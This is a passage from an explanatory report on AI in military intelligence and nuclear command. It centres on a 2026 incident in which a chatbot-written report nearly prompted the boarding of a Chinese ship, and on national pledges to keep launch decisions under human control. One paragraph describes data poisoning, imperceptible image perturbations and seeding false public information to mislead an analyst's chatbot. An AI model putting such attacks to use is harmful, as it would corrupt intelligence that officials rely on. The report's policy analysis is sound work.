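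Nearly all of this rests on four people whom CNN did not name. Only two of them described the preparations for boarding, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command didn't respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond either. Because the four sources agree on the outline, something close to this probably happened. The details are less certain, especially since CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

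The chatbot could have invented the cargo, or it could have drawn a bad conclusion from a real entry in the manifest, since some industrial equipment is useful both in ordinary factories and in weapons programs. Many news stories called the mistake a hallucination, which usually means that a language model made something up. An analyst could catch an invented item by checking the original documents, but catching a bad conclusion might require an engineer who knew what the equipment was for.

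It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. This may not matter much, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial products.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war," which is probably too strong. Boarding a Chinese ship by force on a false accusation would have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, and someone might have been shot. But China would have had many responses short of war, and American officials stopped the operation before anyone reached the ship. The danger was similar to that of the false alarm of June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines. In both cases, people took the first steps toward using force because of a computer's mistake, but several decisions remained before anyone would have fired.

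Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an investigation a few days later. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, to have unrestricted access to the evidence. They also wanted to know about any other serious failures the government had not disclosed. Their letter relied on public news reports, so it doesn't confirm CNN's account. No official findings appear to have come out since.

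The incident had no direct connection to the American nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons were relevant only because of the ship's supposed cargo and because China has them. Missile warnings pass through a different system, with dedicated sensors and officers trained to compare their readings, so the incident doesn't show that a chatbot could trigger a nuclear alert.

It also doesn't show that AI makes more mistakes than analysts working alone, because CNN reported no error rate for either. People wrote false intelligence reports long before chatbots. The Maritime Executive notes that CNN's sources described similar earlier AI errors, which suggests that this one wasn't isolated, but the sources gave no numbers.

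The incident shows how an AI error can get past several people who could each have stopped it. Every important step had a human in the loop. An analyst asked the question and sent the report, and commanders chose to act on it.

### Why people didn't catch it sooner

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, is the obvious explanation for the analyst's mistake. The Federation of American Scientists cites considerable research on it. People often assume that machines are more reliable than other people, and may follow a machine's instructions even when they see good reasons not to. They can also lose skills they no longer practice, which would make it harder for them to notice an error or cope if the machine failed.

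But automation bias can't fully explain the commanders' behavior, since they seem to have thought a human analyst had written the report. Their problem was that the report no longer showed its sources. The analyst could compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest, but everyone who read only the finished report saw a confident conclusion in a familiar format.

This can weaken a series of checks. Suppose four people handle a report, and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing an error if they can see the original evidence. If all four can see it and work independently, the chance that the error gets past them is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If only the first person can see it, the chance is 50 percent, because the other three sign the report without being able to catch the error.

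The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, according to Schuler, but CNN found that organizations used different tools and safety procedures and had no common standard for verifying AI output. A label showing which sentences came from a chatbot, with links to the documents behind them, would have given commanders a reason to check before the aircraft took off. Such labeling would be a more realistic goal than the one in the senators' letter, which calls for standards that ensure no intelligence report contains an AI-generated error.

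Speed also makes checking harder. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military "AI-first," with AI helping in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. One aim is to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. Suppose an office writes 100 reports a month, one in 100 contains a serious error, and staff can thoroughly check 50. About one bad report gets through every two months. If AI lets the office write 500 reports a month and staff can still check only 50, between four and five bad reports get through each month. Even if AI halved the error rate, more than two a month would still get through.

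The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying one of the targets was a school, a failure that fits this pattern. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's best-known AI project, said there was no excuse for a command that didn't verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Telling the remaining staff to check the machine's work won't achieve much if the experts have left.

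### From a false report to a nuclear decision

Officials could check the ship report because a cargo ship is slow and they could have postponed the boarding for a day with little harm. If the boarding had gone ahead, the crew could have opened the containers and found that the report was wrong. A president deciding whether to launch on warning may have less than ten minutes, and can't recall the missiles after learning that the warning was false.

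A false report could do its damage before that decision even began. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day was one in 1,000, and a single sensor's alarm was real about half the time. Suppose an AI-written report convinces officers that the enemy is preparing to strike, so that they now put the chance at one in 100. If the sensor then gives an alarm, they should judge it about 91 percent likely to be real:

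(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

A false report has moved the officers from even odds to near certainty, although the sensor is no more accurate than before and their reasoning was correct. Software with no connection to a missile could influence a launch in this way. This influence would be especially hard to notice because an investigation of the warning system would find every part working properly.

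Such a report could easily reach people who make nuclear decisions, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, data and staff, which specialists call entanglement. The Federation of American Scientists expects new nuclear command systems to become more closely integrated with conventional ones. An attack on a satellite or network that serves both could look like the start of a nuclear war, even if the attacker only wanted to weaken the conventional forces.

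Entanglement affects software in a similar way. An AI program might get approval to find trucks in satellite images for a conventional war. If it labels one of them a mobile missile launcher leaving its base, that label may end up in a briefing about nuclear forces, although nobody tested the program for that purpose. Some specialists suggest keeping nuclear computers physically separate from other networks. That would help stop software from spreading, but an officer could still read a false report and repeat its conclusion in a meeting.

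An enemy could also cause the error deliberately. Attackers can tamper with an AI system's training data, which is known as data poisoning, or fool the software with changes to an image that are too small for people to notice. The chatbot in the ship incident used public information as well as classified intelligence. There is no sign that anyone planted false information about the cargo, but a government might be able to mislead such a system without breaking into a classified network, by publishing something false and waiting for an analyst to ask about it.

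Fear of fakes can also do harm. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). Leaders who no longer trust what they see on a screen might ignore a real warning, which would break the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. Automation bias threatens the "never" side.

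### Could AI make nuclear decisions safer?

AI could improve early warning. Sensors produce far more data than people can examine, and software can compare a signal with thousands of earlier ones in seconds. Participants at both meetings of the Federation of American Scientists thought AI could improve intelligence processing, and some wanted to use it to give leaders more time to decide. Some also thought it might offset human advisers' biases by analyzing the facts in a more balanced way.

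In a missile attack, however, AI can save only a few minutes. On Bruce Blair's timeline, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess the satellite data, so software that did their work instantly would save no more than that. It couldn't make radar confirmation come sooner, because the radars can't detect the missiles until they come into view.

Three extra minutes would still be valuable to a president who has only seven or eight to decide. But the president could lose them if commanders used the time to prepare more options, or if an enemy responded to faster American decisions by speeding up its own. One panelist at the 2026 meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Planning to ride out an attack before retaliating would give the president far more time and would not require AI.

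AI seems more useful in the days before an attack, when people have time to check it. Luke O'Brien's example is the Soviet cargo ship that probably took warheads to Cuba in 1962, when AI might have connected the CIA's photographs in time. In the similar 2026 incident, a chatbot wrongly connected a cargo ship with nuclear weapons.

Suppose one voyage in 100,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and screening software flags 95 percent of those voyages but also one in 1,000 innocent ones. For every 100,000 voyages, it will flag about 100 harmless ships and one guilty one. This would greatly help an analyst, who could investigate 101 ships instead of 100,000, but a flag alone would be a very poor reason to send an armed team to board a ship.

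The same applies to nuclear warning. An AI gives officers something they can check if it directs them to a second sensor or tells them that a satellite may be detecting reflected sunlight, as a Soviet satellite did in 1983 while Stanislav Petrov was on duty. If it gives them only a percentage, they can only accept or ignore it.

### Would leaders ever hand over the decision?

Many people in the field think that no leader would give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and that this debate therefore exaggerates the danger. At the 2025 workshop, participants with government experience said that people who work on nuclear command are unwilling to take risks with it, and that national leaders are mostly older and may be slow to trust AI. But others at the workshop said that leaders are often more willing to accept AI than the people who work below them.

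History mostly supports the first group. Soviet leaders seem to have rejected a fully automatic system even when they feared a surprise attack, and Eisenhower was uneasy about delegating authority even to his senior commanders.

But a leader can refuse to delegate the decision and still depend on AI for most of what goes into it. In the case of the Chinese ship, for example, nobody had given the chatbot authority to board. If AI sorts the satellite data, summarizes the enemy's movements and drafts the options, a president could retain full control of the decision and still choose a response to an attack that isn't happening. Most nuclear states have promised in some form to keep a human in the loop, but those promises don't address this problem unless they also cover the information that reaches the human.

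Testing could reveal how serious the problem is. The Federation of American Scientists recommends evaluating the people and the software together, because a model that performs well alone may still mislead the officers who use it. In an essay published with that recommendation, Ankit Panda suggests expanding the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons, because using AI for a long time can change how people behave.

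A good test might insert false AI-written reports into an exercise, measure how many the officers catch and how quickly, and check whether labels and links to the original evidence help. It would need to run on separate computers, because a realistic test on a live system caused the false alarm of November 1979.

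## Promises and laws that keep the launch decision human

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States has written part of that promise into law. Most of these promises are a sentence or two long. Their exact wording matters because some cover only the last step, and a machine can shape a launch decision well before anyone gives an order.

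### The Western promises of 2022

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the joint paper's central promise to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

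The word "informing" makes this promise unusually broad. Satellite warnings, intelligence reports and lists of possible responses all inform a decision, so on a literal reading the three states promised to keep people involved in producing these too, wherever they are critical.

The US Department of Defense made its own commitment to human control that October, according to Readly's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a magazine article. In 2023 the State Department put the joint paper's language into the first draft of a voluntary declaration on military AI that it wanted other governments to join, but the published version omits that language. The Trump administration repeated the promise in the US report to the 2026 NPT conference and kept the broad wording, including the word "informing."

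### What Congress passed and didn't pass

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for a nuclear launch.

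The annual defense act of 2024 contains a weaker provision. It sets a US policy, Kimball reports, that adding AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out the president's decisions. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so the policy seems to rule out a machine that carries out a launch order unless an officer stops it. But the requirement applies only after the president has decided, so an AI could assess the warning and recommend the strike without violating it.

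The 2023 bill would also have had more force than a statement of policy. Officials who spent money in violation of the bill would have broken the law, and auditors could have looked for the spending. A statement of policy mostly describes the government's intentions to officials, and Congress can change it in any later defense act. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit, considers national policies inadequate because they can be changed, and wants enforceable prohibitions.

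### Biden and Xi in Lima

Before Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023, specialists thought nuclear command would be the easiest AI topic for the two countries to agree on. One told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute called it "pretty low-hanging fruit." Even so, the meeting produced no formal agreement.

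The agreement came a year later, in Lima on November 16, 2024. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point, and Reuters described the agreement as the first such declaration by the two countries.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that nobody had feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI, and called the principle of human control "a good place to start," according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

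This promise is narrower than the Western one of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. But it usefully extends beyond AI, so a government that let a simple circuit launch its missiles would also break it.

### Seven states out of nine

Jensen and colleagues name the seven states that have made a commitment in some form. The commitments vary a great deal.

| State | Main commitment | What it covers |
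|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper of 2022, agreement with China in 2024, defense act of 2024, NPT report of 2026 | Informing, making and executing the decision |
| Britain and France | Joint paper of 2022 | Informing and executing the decision |
| China | Agreement with the United States in 2024 | The decision |
| Russia | NPT report of May 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment |
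| Pakistan | International blueprint on military AI, 2024 | "Human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions |
| India | Form unclear | Unclear |
| Israel | None | |
| North Korea | None | |

India's place on the list is the least certain. In October 2025, Su and colleagues described only unofficial discussion there, among retired officers and academics. India may have made a statement since then, or Jensen and colleagues may be using a looser standard.

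Russia's report calls its approach an "immutable constant," but the wording is open to broad interpretation. A Russian leader who switched on Perimeter's reported automatic mode could argue that a human had played the decisive role by doing so.

Israel has never officially acknowledged that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make public promises about who would launch them. North Korea is more worrying because a law it adopted in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That could mean launch by a machine or by officers given the authority in advance. North Korea also has the same motive that led to Perimeter, since its arsenal is small and its leader has reason to fear being killed at the start of a war.

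In December 2025, a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on AI systems in nuclear command, if they hadn't already. Kimball quotes its demand that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons."

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. At the White House in September, Xi was already calling for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites the White House as saying that the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence."

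Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. They also discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control."

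The claim of a military agreement comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he said the agreement applied to any "major military operation."

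Only the first promise would cover a computer's decision to move a single drone. Both would cover a nuclear launch, although neither mentions nuclear weapons. A person can also be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. If American and Chinese officials later disagree about what their presidents accepted, they will have no text to consult. The sentence from Lima is the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons because both governments published a version of it.

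### Keeping the promise by pressing a button

Suppose an AI reads the data from every satellite and radar, concludes that an attack is 97 percent likely, chooses a response and drafts the order. The president sees the conclusion on a screen and has 90 seconds to press a button marked "confirm." Because nothing launches unless the president presses it, the government could truthfully say that a human controls the decision.

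The protection a president adds depends on how often he or she would reject a false warning from the machine. If the president would confirm 95 out of 100 false warnings, requiring his or her approval prevents only 5 percent of mistaken launches. With twenty minutes to decide, direct access to the sensor data and advisers willing to disagree, the same president might confirm only 5 out of 100, which would prevent 95 percent. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that requires only a human decision.

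The table applies three of the promises to four possible systems.

| System | Joint paper of 2022 | Lima agreement of 2024 | Bessent's account of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI decides and launches alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An AI launches unless an officer cancels within three minutes | Probably forbidden | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| A leader switches on automatic retaliation during a crisis | Probably forbidden | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
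| The president has 90 seconds to confirm an AI's recommendation | Open to dispute | Allowed | Allowed |

These disputes are possible because governments haven't agreed on what "human control" means. Su and colleagues point out that one country may take it to mean a human in the loop, while another may take it to mean a human on the loop, who can only stop a launch already under way.

In earlier talks on autonomous weapons in general, China tended to count only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off, according to Breaking Defense. This definition let China support a ban that would leave out the vast majority of the systems a military might want. It would also leave out a nuclear launch system with an off switch.

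The joint paper's promise is stronger because it also covers "informing" the decision, but AI is spreading fastest in that part of the process. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. This doesn't necessarily break the promise, since people are presumably still involved. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions what human control would mean if leaders depended on AI assessments, or had too little time to decide without them.

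### Why outsiders can't check the software

Arms control has usually limited things that satellites can count. Kimball writes that the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers and China has an estimated 550, and argues that the three countries could check a freeze on those numbers from a distance. Satellites cannot see launch software, and the same computers and cables can run with or without an automatic mode.

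In the British surveys on automated threats, the threatening state would have had to prove that its system was turned on. A state that promises human control has to prove that it has no such system. This is even harder, because one successful test can show that a machine is able to launch a missile by itself, but no number of tests can show that it will always wait for a person.

An inspector who managed to see the code would still need to confirm that it was the code in use. If the program used machine learning, even seeing all of it might not be enough, because its builders may not be able to explain how it reaches a conclusion. Su and colleagues cite a Chinese scholar, Lu Chuanying, who worries that this opacity would make people doubt a nuclear control system in an emergency.

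Inspectors would also have to agree on where to look. Su and colleagues explain that in China, the term "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, making decisions and directing forces, so the two countries could sign the same statement about nuclear command while promising different things.

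A weak inspection provides very little reassurance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a hidden automatic mode, and that an inspection would find it one time in ten. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

Inspecting hardware could work somewhat better. Inspectors might confirm that a crew has to turn keys and that no cable bypasses the keys. This could help rule out a fully automatic launch at that site, but it wouldn't rule out a president merely confirming a computer's recommendation. Even the owners can be wrong about their hardware, as the Air Force learned when it found that one person could launch a newer BOMARC missile.

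### Fail-safe reviews

Because outsiders can check so little, some proposals rely on governments to check themselves, for example through fail-safe reviews. These are broad, independent reviews, repeated from time to time, of whether an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorized act could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The 1962 safety survey that found the BOMARC fault was a small version of such a review.

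The main appeal of a review is that a government can conduct it without waiting for its rivals. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that a system behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. Software also changes quickly. If a military replaced an AI model every six months and held a review every five years, nine out of ten versions would enter service without being reviewed.

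Reviewers could deal with this by requiring a new check whenever a model or its job changes. They should also test what officers do with the machine's output, because a review that only checked for a human in the chain would approve the case of the president with 90 seconds to decide.

A secret review does nothing to reassure a rival. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Governments would probably leave out the most sensitive uses, but publishing a report would at least put their account on record, and leaks or defectors could later contradict it.

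### Barriers inside the system

Kimball also wants technical barriers, or "firebreaks," that would prevent nuclear escalation unless a human approves it. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to the launch system, and planners would not use AI to select nuclear targets.

Physical separation is a good idea because it is simple. If no cable connects the AI to the launch system, neither a software error nor a hacker can send an order from one to the other. But false reports could still reach the president, and they seem the more likely way for AI to contribute to a nuclear war.

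Nuclear weapons must always launch when properly ordered and never otherwise, a problem known as the always/never dilemma. An automated barrier could block a valid order, so commanders will want a way to override it. An enemy or a confused officer could then use the override too.

### More time to decide

Another proposal is to stop planning for prompt retaliation. Suppose it takes four minutes to check a warning against one independent source, and that each check catches 80 percent of false warnings. A president with eight minutes has time for two checks, and 4 percent of false warnings get past both. With twenty minutes there is time for five, and only about 0.03 percent get through:

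0.2² = 4%, and 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%.

Real checks are never completely independent, so the improvement would be smaller. It would still be valuable, because extra time helps whether the mistake came from an AI, a faulty chip or a person. Extra time also removes much of the reason for using AI to speed up the decision.

A state that waits might lose its land-based missiles, but that seems a reasonable risk for countries with submarines at sea. Waiting is the best of the remedies because each country could change its own plans without verifying anything about its rival's software. It is also one of the hardest to persuade military planners to accept, since they have defended the option of firing promptly for decades.

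### A phone line and a treaty

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both measures could help if a software fault caused a launch or a threatening movement of forces, because the government responsible might have only minutes to explain.

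The other side would still have to believe the explanation, since an attacker might also claim that its first missile was an accident. It would be more likely to believe an explanation sent through a channel that officials had used honestly for smaller incidents. The Chinese ship could have been one such incident, although the Americans would have been reluctant to warn a crew they suspected of smuggling nuclear parts.

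Kimball would ideally like the nuclear-armed states to sign a binding agreement to keep launch decisions under human control, but the political climate makes one unlikely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and that year's NPT conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes a broad treaty even less likely.

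An unverified treaty can also fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program in violation of it. However, a state has less to gain by secretly automating nuclear launch, because an automatic launch system can't deter enemies who don't know about it, while a biological weapon still works if it is kept secret. A government might build a secret launch system anyway to reassure its own leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Even so, the weaker incentive to cheat could make a treaty worth having without good inspections, especially if writing it required negotiators to define human control.

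### Is a modest promise better than none?

A short declaration is easy to make, and officials within the government who object to an automatic launch mode can cite it as the president's public commitment. It may also calm a rival who fears that the other side has already automated, and so reduce the pressure to do the same. A threat like the one in the British surveys becomes harder to use, because a leader who has promised human control would have to admit breaking that promise to claim that a computer was in charge.

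The objection to such a promise is that it rules out a step nobody was about to take and doesn't limit the AI that militaries are already adding to intelligence, planning and warning. Sullivan himself said that neither country was about to hand over its weapons. People who hear that humans remain in control may also assume that someone has dealt with the problem. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements now have to turn it into operational safeguards.

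Each argument is right about a different danger. A promise makes a machine like Colossus less likely, but it does very little to protect against a president who trusts a bad assessment. Whether the promise was a good place to start depends on what follows it, and the first two years were not encouraging. In Lima the two governments published matching sentences about nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen they reached an agreement that Bessent described on television in broader and vaguer words, with no definition of the human role.
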